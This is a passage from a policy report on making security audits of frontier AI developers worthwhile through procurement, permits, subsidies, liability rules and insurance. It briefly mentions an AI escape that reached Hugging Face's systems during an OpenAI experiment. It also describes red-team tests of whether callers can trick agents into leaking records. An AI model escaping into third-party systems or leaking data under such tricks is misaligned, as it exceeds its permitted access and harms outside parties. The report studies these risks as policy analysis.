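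The May version of the House's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a framework for approving and deploying AI models on Pentagon systems more quickly, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. If the Pentagon gave audited developers priority, they could recover some of the time that repairs take. The framework would give developers no reason to be audited if it sped up approval equally for unaudited models.

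Canada's new cyber security certification scheme for defence suppliers reduces the cost for companies that bid and lose. In its first stage, suppliers need a basic self-assessment only when they are about to win a contract. From spring 2027, some contracts will require assessment by an accredited outsider, according to MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026). An audit of a frontier developer could take months, so waiting until a developer is about to win a contract would work less well. An agency could instead pay for part of each finalist's audit, or accept a recent audit that another customer had required.

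The law firm Freshfields argues that defence contractors that invested early in meeting security requirements gained a valuable advantage over competitors. But if a purchasing rule is withdrawn a few months before it begins, as CMMC's second phase was, a contractor that waited has saved its money and lost nothing. A reliable start date may therefore matter as much as the size of the contract.

### Permits, land and power

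A faster permit would save a developer time, which is what it is most likely to lose in fixing the problems an audit finds. Suppose a new data centre would earn $30 million a month in profit and a security agreement would bring approval three months sooner. The developer would gain $90 million, nine times the $10 million shortfall in the example.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed "special compute zones", where companies could get faster approval for data centres and power in return for meeting security standards. President Biden issued a related order in January 2025, which told the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for large AI data centres and attached security requirements. In July 2025, President Trump replaced it with an order that speeds up permits for large data centres but sets no security standard for model weights.

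Once every large data centre qualifies for faster approval, the government has less left to offer audited ones. It could still give audited sites priority for federal land or scarce grid connections, but that would push other sites down the queue. Neighbours may also object if the government spends less time examining a data centre's effect on their water or air because its models are better protected.

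This tool applies to whoever builds the data centre, which may be a cloud company rather than the developer. The builder can control the doors, cameras and network equipment, but may not control which of the developer's engineers can read the weights. The agreement would have to bind both companies. Otherwise, the developer could train its model in a secure data centre and keep a copy on a poorly guarded server elsewhere.

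A permit also gives officials less leverage after construction. A developer could pass an audit, open the site and then loosen its security controls. Officials would be reluctant to close a data centre that cost billions of dollars over a missing background check. A lease on public land lets them impose a milder penalty, by raising the rent or refusing to let the tenant expand until it passes another audit.

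### Subsidies

#### Tax credits

A profitable American company can already deduct an audit fee as an ordinary business expense. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, this saves $210,000 on a $1 million audit. A tax credit would add to that saving, but a developer with no tax to pay couldn't use a nonrefundable credit until it made a profit. Congress could make the credit refundable, so that loss-making developers would receive cash.

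Subsidising security in this way has some precedent. In 2018, Maryland created a credit that repays small companies half the price of certain cybersecurity products and services from local suppliers. The credit rewards the purchase without requiring evidence that the buyer became harder to attack.

A credit for frontier audits would have the same weakness. With a 25% credit, a developer could collect $1 million by relabelling $4 million of routine security work as "audit services". A developer might also choose a shallow review, because the credit rate would be the same for a poor audit as for a good one. A government could limit this by approving the auditors, capping the claim and requiring at least AAL-2.

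#### Grants

Grants suit work that no single developer wants to pay for because its rivals would benefit too. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments, philanthropists and developers fund research and trial audits to make AAL-3 and AAL-4 practical. Britain's £11 million fund for new assurance methods is similar. Such grants could eventually reduce audit fees and staff time for everyone, but they would not make an old storage system easier to replace.

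Grants for repairs help with a larger cost but can reward neglect. If the government pays to fix whatever the auditor finds, it will buy new locks for a careless developer but give nothing to one that installed good locks last year. Other developers may then put off repairs until the next round of grants. The government could reduce this temptation by paying only part of the bill, and only after an auditor has confirmed the repair.

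#### Publicly funded audits

The Pentagon already offers its contractors some security help through its Cyber Crime Center and the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) notes that these services remained available during the CMMC review. A government could similarly offer frontier developers a full security audit, with inspectors who know how foreign intelligence services work.

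A free audit would help a small developer, and the auditor would not depend on the developer to hire it again. But the audit would leave the developer in the example $9 million short, because the developer would still have to pay for the delay. A developer might also accept the free audit, learn its weaknesses and keep the results secret. The government could require it to publish the auditor's conclusion in return, but some developers with poor security would then decline.

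If the government offered a fixed payment for passing, it would not have to estimate each developer's delay. With a payment of $12 million to each developer that an audit placed at SL3 or above, the developer in the example would accept, because its gains would rise to $28 million, against costs of $26 million. If six developers passed, the payments would total $72 million, and some of that would go to companies that would have been audited anyway. A payment twelve times the audit fee would also give developers a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor, so the government would have to choose the auditor itself.

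## Should an audit protect a developer in court?

In the invented calculation above, lower expected liability was worth only $1.5 million to the developer. A legislature could make that benefit much larger by exempting audited developers from paying for some or all of the harm their models cause. California considered such an exemption in 2025 and then withdrew it. The law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 lets a court take an audit into account but does little more.

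### What negligence means

People are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would and somebody else is hurt as a result. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarises the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries resulting from their "want of ordinary care". A victim who sues must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused harm that the law compensates.

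To decide what care is reasonable, judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula. A defendant is negligent if the burden of the precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) times its size (*L*):

*B < P × L*

In the earlier example, a control cost $50 million a year and would have prevented $180 million a year in expected harm to outsiders. A developer that did without it was negligent by Hand's formula, but real juries seldom get figures this clear.

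If a developer is sued after a theft, an audit can help either side. The developer could use it to show that competent outsiders examined its controls and found them sound, but the victims could use it to show that the developer was warned about the flaw months before the theft and did nothing. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to give customers' lawyers a report by the security firm that had investigated it. A developer that fears having to hand over a similar report may prefer an auditor who puts little in writing.

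Passing an audit against the industry's usual standard would not settle whether a developer was negligent. In 1932 an appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them. Similarly, if every frontier developer guarded its model weights badly, all of them could be negligent.

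Victims of a weight theft would face other obstacles. The developer would blame the thief, so the victims would have to show that the theft and misuse were foreseeable. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. And if a foreign government used the stolen model, the victims might never find out which model it was.

A California law stops a developer from using the defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 316* (2025). This would matter more after an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face than after a theft.

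### One theft under four rules

Suppose an auditor examines a developer's main weight storage in March and finds it secure. In September, criminals copy the weights from a forgotten backup, remove the model's safeguards and use it to attack water companies. The attacks wreck pumps and make thousands of people ill, causing $2 billion in harm. The victims are certain to prove every part of their case except that the developer was careless. Without an audit, they would have a 60% chance of proving that.

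The law could give the audit four different strengths. The probabilities and the cap are invented.

| Rule | Victims' chance of winning | Most they can recover | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 60% | $2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| The audit is evidence | 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| The audit creates a presumption of reasonable care | 45% | $2 billion | $900 million |
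| The audit is a complete defence | 0% | Nothing | Nothing |
| The audit caps damages at $200 million | 50% | $200 million | $100 million |

If the audit is only evidence, the jury hears that the developer passed it, but also that the auditor never saw the backup.

Under a presumption of care, the court assumes the developer was careful until the victims show otherwise. This may add little protection, because victims in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness. The presumption would matter more if the law required unusually strong evidence to overcome it.

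If an audit certificate is a complete defence, victims get nothing, however careless the developer was, and the backup is irrelevant. If the certificate caps damages instead, victims can still win, but they recover at most 10% of their losses.

The rule also affects what the developer does before any theft. Suppose a regular search for stray copies would cost $8 million a year and cut the yearly chance of this theft by one percentage point. It would save the public $20 million a year. The developer's expected legal bill would fall by $10 million a year if the audit were evidence and by $9 million under the presumption, so the search would pay for itself. The bill would fall by $1 million under the cap and would not change under the complete defence. Ignoring its own losses from a theft, the developer would skip the search under either of those two rules.

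### How California's shield shrank

SB 813 originally offered developers a complete defence. The version of 26 March 2025, reproduced in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025), let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries" was "an affirmative defense to liability" for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Sen. McNerney's office presented legal protection as a reward for developers that met the voluntary standards.

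The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that buys a certified system for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't sue the company or the developer. The committee added that companies would have a reason not to investigate certified systems, since knowing about a danger might make the harm look intentional.

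Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people, argued that the defence was unnecessary. It said courts can already consider whether a company followed good standards, and if a certifier's standards were poor, people harmed by the certifier's customers should not lose their rights. Three advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, urged McNerney to remove the defence. They pointed out that it would protect a developer that recklessly cut corners. Business groups also opposed the bill, but largely because they found its terms vague and wanted industry to have more say in the standards.

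At the April hearing, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with "a rebuttable presumption of due care". The presumption would protect only the developer, and "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption" could overcome it. In the theft example, records of the forgotten backup might have been enough to overcome it.

The presumption did not last either. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported in October that Fathom, the AI safety nonprofit that sponsored the bill, planned to bring it back with a different kind of legal protection. But a Senate analysis of the January 2026 version lists no protection among its provisions. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill now lacked "clear incentives".

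The final wording came from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2026. According to the committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), McNerney accepted a clause making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The committee attributes the clause to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders, so the public record doesn't show who asked for it, although it does show who attacked the original shield.

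### What the signed clause does

The clause covers audits that follow a standard "identified under this chapter", but it is hard to tell which standards those are. The July version of the bill would have created a commission to publish standards for AI systems, but lawmakers dropped the commission in August. The signed text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, requires a state agency only to identify and consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs. It is too early to know whether an audit against RAND's SL4 would count, though it might if the agency mentions RAND's levels.

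The clause also does not require that an IVO did the audit or that the developer passed. Read literally, it makes the fact that an audit took place relevant, whatever the auditor found. Depending on the findings, either the developer or the victims could use the report.

In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm calls the clause's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The Business Software Alliance, in a letter reproduced by CalMatters, warned instead that courts could come to expect voluntary audits, so that a developer without one would look careless. That would worry a trade group, but it would also give developers a reason to be audited without weakening victims' claims.

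### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, who advised on California's November report, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments require AI companies to buy the services of licensed private regulators. Because companies would have to take part, governments would not need to offer them legal protection in return.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, proposed voluntary certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. They would lose that protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the government could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations. Axios credits Ball with helping to come up with the idea that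 Fathom promoted, but the first version of SB 813 was broader than his proposal because it covered more than misuse and protected even grossly negligent developers.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants stricter liability. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that courts should treat some advanced AI development as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then pay for the harm even if they had been careful, which would encourage them to look for precautions that no court or auditor had thought of. Weil also wants punitive damages in cases that nearly became catastrophes, because a developer could not pay for a full catastrophe and would otherwise ignore part of the risk.

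Under Weil's rule, an audit would help a developer by preventing harm, but a certificate alone would not protect it in court. His approach works poorly for espionage, because the victims may never trace their injuries to the stolen model. Audits can find weak security before anyone is hurt, so a state has good reason to require them even if it also makes liability stricter.

### A broad shield for a shallow audit

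If the yearly chance of the theft in the example were 3%, a complete defence would save the developer an expected $36 million a year. That is 60 times the highest cost estimate for an AAL-1 audit, which relies mostly on what the company says. The developer would therefore look for the most lenient certifier that the law allowed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee expected certifiers to lower their standards to compete for such clients, and noted that the bill's worst penalty for certifiers was loss of their designation.

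Existing laws and proposals suggest several ways to limit a shield:

- It could cover only the systems that the auditor examined, for as long as the audit's conditions still held.
- It could require a minimum depth, such as AAL-2.
- It could exclude gross negligence, recklessness and deceit, as Ball proposes.
- It could end if the developer knew about a weakness and failed to fix it within a reasonable time.
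- It could block only punitive damages, so that victims still recovered their losses.

The first limit would deny protection to the developer in the example, because the auditor never saw the backup. But a legislature that adds all five limits gives developers much less reason to volunteer. Illinois avoids this problem by making audits compulsory, so it has little reason to encourage participation by limiting victims' rights.

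### What earlier safe harbours achieved

American states have tried similar bargains for data breaches. Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, gives a company a defence to some lawsuits over stolen personal information if it has a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or ISO/IEC 27001. The company does not need an outside audit, but it would have to prove its compliance in court.

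| Law | What it offers | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | A defence to certain data-breach claims | Follow a recognised security framework |
| Utah, 2021 | A similar defence, unless the company ignored a known threat | Follow a recognised framework or the law's own requirements |
| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Follow a recognised framework |
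| Iowa, 2023 | A defence similar to Ohio's | Follow a recognised framework |
| Tennessee, 2024 | Protection from class actions, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Nothing extra |
| Texas, 2025 | No punitive damages for companies with fewer than 250 employees | Follow security rules that depend on the company's size |

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a safe harbour in 2024 because he thought it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

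There is little public evidence that these laws made companies more secure. Many data-breach cases settle before a judge rules on any defence, and companies rarely disclose why they adopted a framework. Ohio's law would also give little protection to a developer whose model weights were stolen, because weights are not customers' personal information.

In 2021, Congress chose a milder reward for hospitals and insurers, one that leaves patients' right to sue unchanged. When the health department sets fines or decides how long an audit should last, it must consider whether the organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months.

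#### The SAFETY Act

The federal SAFETY Act of 2002 comes closer to making companies earn their legal protection. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress feared that companies would not sell anti-terrorism products if one failure could bankrupt them. Under the Act, the Department of Homeland Security reviews evidence that a product or service works. If the department approves it, the seller's liability after an act of terrorism is capped at the amount of insurance the department requires the seller to carry. A higher level of approval, called certification, also creates a presumption that the seller is not liable, which victims can overcome only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the application.

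Hundreds of products and services have received approval, including security programmes at sports stadiums. This shows that companies will submit to a government review in return for protection, but not that the review made stadiums safer.

The protection is largely untested. After a gunman killed dozens of concertgoers in Las Vegas in 2017, MGM Resorts argued that the Act shielded it because its security contractor's services were certified, although the government had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million before any court decided the question.

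An approval normally lasts at least five years, which is far too long for a frontier developer's security. The Act protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology after terrorist attacks, so it would not ordinarily cover a developer if a spy stole its model weights. Congress could copy the Act's best feature, the requirement that a public agency examine the evidence before granting protection.

### Who can sue the auditor

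Auditors have more reason to be careful if they can be sued for negligence. In 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that AI auditors should face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 813 neither creates a new right to sue auditors nor protects them from lawsuits under existing law.

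The client usually has the clearest claim against the auditor. In 2015 the casino company Affinity Gaming sued the security firm Trustwave, alleging that it had wrongly told Affinity a breach was contained. A developer whose auditor overlooked an obvious backup might make a similar claim, but audit contracts often limit what the client can recover.

Other people who relied on the report have a harder time suing the auditor. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's supreme court held that a financial auditor's general duty of care is to the client. Outsiders may still sue over a careless false statement if the auditor meant to influence them in a particular transaction. A hospital would therefore have a better case if the auditor knew that the developer wanted the report to win the hospital's contract than if the hospital had simply found the summary online.

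Merrick Bank brought a suit of this kind in 2008. It sued Savvis for certifying the security of a payment processor from which hackers later stole card data. The bank put its losses at about $16 million.

People who suffer physical injuries may not need to have read the audit report to sue the auditor. Courts sometimes hold an inspector responsible if it took on work meant to protect others and did it carelessly. The water companies' customers could try this argument, but they would have to show that a careful auditor would have found the backup and prevented the theft.

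Unlimited liability could drive auditors out of a field that already has too few. An auditor that charged $1 million could not pay $2 billion in damages, and a small nonprofit could not pay even $20 million. Germany caps financial auditors' liability. After Wirecard collapsed, it raised the cap for audits of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. A similar rule for AI would let auditors survive an honest mistake while leaving them liable for uncapped damages if they issued a reckless report.

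### Protection for testers

Auditors who try to break into systems also risk prosecution. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its buildings, and a county sheriff arrested two of the company's testers inside a courthouse. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. An auditor who tests a data centre should therefore have written permission from both the developer and the cloud company that owns the building.

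Researchers working without a developer's contract have less legal protection than hired auditors. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but this does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Such a promise would help outsiders report flaws in public products, but it would not give them access to the systems that store model weights.

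This protection for testers harms victims much less than a shield for developers would, provided that it covers only testers who stay within agreed limits and report what they find. It should not excuse a test that gets into a third party's systems. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment, and OpenAI could not have given permission on its behalf.

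## Can insurers make audits pay?

A developer that fears lawsuits over a theft can buy insurance against them, which gives the insurer a reason to want an accurate audit.

The insurer begins by estimating how likely a loss is and how much it would have to pay. It cannot simply take the developer's word that its systems are secure, so it may ask for an independent audit. If the auditor finds strong defences, the insurer can lower the premium, raise the maximum payout or cover harms it would otherwise exclude. If the auditor finds weaknesses, the insurer can require the developer to fix them before cover begins. The insurer can check again when the policy comes up for renewal, usually after a year.

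Insurance can also make security worse, because a company that expects its insurer to pay for a theft has less reason to prevent one. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways that insurers counter it, such as making the customer pay part of any loss, monitoring the customer, and refusing claims from customers that broke the policy's terms. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes.

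A yearly check may not be enough for AI. If developers change their security as often as assumed earlier, an audit finding has only about a 28% chance of still being true at renewal, so the policy would have to require the developer to report important changes during the year.

### What halving the risk is worth

Suppose an insurer agrees to pay up to $100 million in claims if someone steals a developer's model weights. It estimates a 2% chance each year of paying the full amount, so its expected loss is $2 million. It adds 50% for costs, profit and uncertainty, and charges $3 million. After an audit, it lowers its estimate to 1% and the premium to $1.5 million. If the audit cost $1 million, the developer is $500,000 better off, before counting staff time and repairs.

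The result depends heavily on the size and price of the policy. Trout reports that cyber insurance premiums are typically 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum payout, and premiums for policies covering technology companies' errors are typically 0.3% to 3%. From conversations with insurers, he estimates that catastrophe cover for frontier developers might cost 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, if that payout were no more than a few hundred million dollars. The table applies some of these rates to hypothetical policies and assumes the audit halves the premium.

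| Maximum payout | Premium rate | Premium before audit | Premium after audit | Saving minus a $1 million fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.5% | $500,000 | $250,000 | –$750,000 |
| $50 million | 3% | $1.5 million | $750,000 | –$250,000 |
| $100 million | 3% | $3 million | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| $300 million | 8% | $24 million | $12 million | $11 million |

A real insurer would probably cut the premium by less than this, because its running costs would not halve. The saving alone is therefore unlikely to pay for an audit unless the cover is large and expensive.

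Getting insured at all may matter more to developers than a discount on premiums. According to Trout, large business customers practically require developers to carry general liability and cyber policies. If an insurer would refuse to cover an unaudited developer, the audit is worth the profit from every contract that requires insurance.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

Older business insurance policies seldom mention AI, so insurers and customers can disagree about what they cover. The law firm Fenwick notes that a cyber policy could cover a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology policy could cover harm from faulty software. Many insurers now want to remove this uncertainty by excluding AI from coverage.

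In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that one exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The definition of generative AI, reproduced in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, so it would apply to the models that frontier developers sell.

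The exclusions are optional, as Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) points out, and other policies may still cover some AI losses. But the think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) says that more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. It cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers with approval can still choose not to use an exclusion.

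A general liability policy with the ISO exclusion would probably not cover a developer for the wrecked pumps or the illnesses in the earlier example about water companies.

A few insurers are instead offering AI cover. CFC added it explicitly to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer governs its AI before they offer cover. CSIS estimates that such specialist products will pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Even $50 million is less than 1% of the $9 billion that a theft cost outsiders in the earlier hypothetical case.

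Frontier developers can buy more insurance than that, but not enough to cover their largest claims. According to CSIS, OpenAI's coverage is reportedly capped at about $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, has tied insurance to an audit against a standard it wrote, AIUC-1. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that systems passing the audit could get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do.

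AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents. arc42's *AIUC-1* describes six principles, including data and privacy, security, safety, reliability and accountability, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says the standard also addresses risks to society. Assessors attack the agent and review evidence about its controls. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, says in *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The resulting insurance can cover false answers, unauthorised actions and data leaks.

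A hospital that wants an agent to answer patients' calls could use these tests to find out whether a caller can trick the agent into revealing someone else's records. But the tests would not show whether an engineer at the company that trained the underlying model could copy its weights. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends AIUC-1 mainly to organisations that deploy agents, and these organisations often don't hold the weights.

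AIUC also sells the insurance that its certificate helps customers get. A lenient standard would bring in more customers, much as lenient ratings bring a credit rating agency more business. Unlike a rating agency, an insurer loses money when a customer it wrongly approved makes a claim. This incentive to be strict is weaker if another insurer bears most of the loss or if a company wants only the certificate, so buyers should ask who would pay the claims.

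### What cyber insurance did for security

Governments have hoped for this kind of discipline before. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, expecting insurers to learn which defences worked and reward companies that adopted them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurance grew but did little to make computer systems more secure.

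The best-known early assessment, Woods and Moore's *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* (2019), drew on earlier studies and interviews with nine underwriters at Lloyd's of London, who decide which risks to accept and at what price. One of the earlier studies found that 45% of the pricing formulas insurers had filed with American regulators ignored information security. Policies also rarely required customers to maintain basic protections.

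Premium discounts were too small to change companies' security much. One underwriter said that good record-keeping would not earn even 10% off, and most security measures cost far more than they saved in premiums. As Woods and Moore point out, insurers mainly rewarded companies for security they already had.

Competition made insurers less demanding. Brokers, who arrange policies and usually earn a percentage of the premium, steered customers towards the insurers that asked the fewest questions. An insurer that demanded an expensive audit would have lost business to one that accepted a phone call instead. The same could happen in AI if several insurers compete for a few developers.

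Insurers were more helpful after an attack, when they gave customers quick access to lawyers and technical experts. All nine underwriters thought this reduced losses. Such access would help less after a theft of model weights.

A wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, then caused insurers heavy losses around 2020. Woods, in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, argues that these losses made room for insurers who could price risk accurately and push customers towards better security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says multifactor login became standard because of insurers' worries. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that some insurers now require such measures, but say insurers still struggle to check that customers apply them properly. For example, a company may turn on multifactor login but miss a few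 old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff also say most insurers still set prices by a company's revenue and industry.

An insurer can make money by charging enough overall, without knowing which of its customers are secure. In 2017, the year of the huge WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers' losses were only 32.4% of their premiums, according to Trout. They charged enough overall, but they did not necessarily charge careful customers less than careless ones. Insurance gives a developer a reason to be audited only if careful customers pay less.

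### Britain's 92% figure

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that began in 2014, certifies that organisations have basic protections against common attacks. The basic certificate relies largely on the organisation's own answers, while for Cyber Essentials Plus an assessor also tests its systems. *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from the government's National Cyber Security Centre, says that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 Years On*, the minister responsible for cybersecurity presented the figure as proof that the scheme works.

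The comparison cannot prove that, because organisations choose whether to apply. Even if the certificate had no effect, certified companies would make 92% fewer claims if only careful companies applied, and careful companies had a 1% chance of making a claim each year while careless ones had a 12.5% chance. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, so those that did may well have been unusual.

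An earlier figure of 80% fewer claims came from comparing organisations with the same insurance policy, according to CyberSmart's *Key Takeaways from the Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation Report* (2024). This controls for differences between policies but not between the companies that held them. CyberSmart also notes that certification often comes with free insurance. Some companies may forget they have it and never claim.

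Cyber Essentials may still prevent some attacks, since basic protections stop common ones. To measure the effect, the government could offer free certification to randomly chosen companies and compare their later losses with those of companies that did not get the offer. Even if the offer reduced losses, that would provide little evidence about defences against a foreign intelligence service, which the scheme was not designed to stop.

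### Why insurers avoid catastrophes

Insurers base prices partly on past losses. They have data on millions of car accidents but almost no thefts of frontier models, and future thefts might not resemble past ones because attackers adapt. Insurers can instead try to model how a loss would happen, but only for dangers they have thought of. Before September 2001, American insurers commonly covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and Trout reports that the price of a given amount of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold.

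Insurers also rely on customers not all suffering losses at once. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year, their insurer expects to pay $100 million. When the losses are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $200 million. But if all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and one flaw could hit them all, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then $10 billion in a single year. The average yearly loss is the same in both cases, but a $10 billion year could bankrupt the insurer.

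Some harms are too large for private insurance. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion available above what they expect to owe, so the hypothetical $1 trillion theft used earlier to test the FRONTIER Act would use up nearly all of it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care if the harm gets worse.

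Theft by a foreign government is especially hard to insure. Schwarcz and Wolff note that many cyber insurers exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. An insurer that will not pay for espionage has no financial reason to ask for an audit against SL4. Even if a developer believes it is covered, the insurer may dispute who carried out the theft. After NotPetya, one insurer refused a claim on a property policy by calling the attack an act of war.

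### Compulsory cover on the nuclear model

American electricity companies faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s and largely refused to build nuclear plants without it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant operators to carry insurance, clarified who would be liable for an accident, and provided government money for losses above what private insurance covered. Insurers pooled their funds to form what became American Nuclear Insurers.

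This insurer does much of what advocates want AI insurers to do. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Trout cites a 1981 study of nuclear insurers' premiums, which implied that the insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The government's estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

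The nuclear schemes limit what victims can recover. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that damage can exceed the American cap on liability. The Paris Convention, an international agreement, combines at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from member states collectively, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). These sums would together cover only a fraction of a $9 billion theft.

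*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes making AI developers liable for certain catastrophes regardless of fault, up to a limit, and requiring them to insure against that liability. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund his 2025 paper.

In that later paper, the requirement would apply only to the few most advanced developers, who would need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary, since a subsidiary would be unlikely to challenge its parent. Trout thinks a broad requirement for $100 million of ordinary cover would achieve little.

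Compulsory insurance could make audits very profitable. If a $2 billion policy cost 8% a year, the premium would be $160 million, and an audit that halved it would save $80 million. The developer in the earlier calculation refused an audit because it would lose $10 million overall, but a saving this large would easily make the audit worthwhile.

But Trout expects insurers to stop offering such cover once the required amount goes much above $500 million. He prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. If they did not set one up, the government could force existing insurers to share the risk, probably at a higher price.

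In a mutual with six equal members, each would bear about $333 million of a $2 billion loss. Each would therefore want to know how well the other five guard their model weights, even though they are rivals. The mutual could employ auditors who told members whether a rival met the standard without revealing its secrets. But the six companies could agree to be lenient with one another, so the government would still need to re-check some audits.

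Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers cannot judge the safety of AI systems any better than they judged computer security, and want governments to require audits and incident reports directly. Trout replies that a government agency would lack the same knowledge, and that an insurer can require particular protections even if it cannot price each one. He concedes that private oversight might discourage governments from building their own expertise.

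Insurers may also try to reduce lawsuits instead of harm. Schwarcz and Wolff say cyber insurers may avoid collecting incident details because victims' lawyers could obtain them. A law that requires AI insurance should therefore also require the auditor to keep full records and send serious findings to the government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, adds that insurance probably won't make developers pay for the harm they cause unless the law first makes them liable.

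Developers could raise some of the money from investors instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn regular payments but can lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. An audit could help investors decide what payments to demand. The bond would need a clear trigger, though, and a secret theft of model weights might not meet it until somebody used them.

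#### Who should pay for the rest?

A state backstop would pay for losses too large for private insurers. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare one for AI but introduce it in stages. It also wants governments to license independent verification organizations, so that insurers can check what developers tell them.

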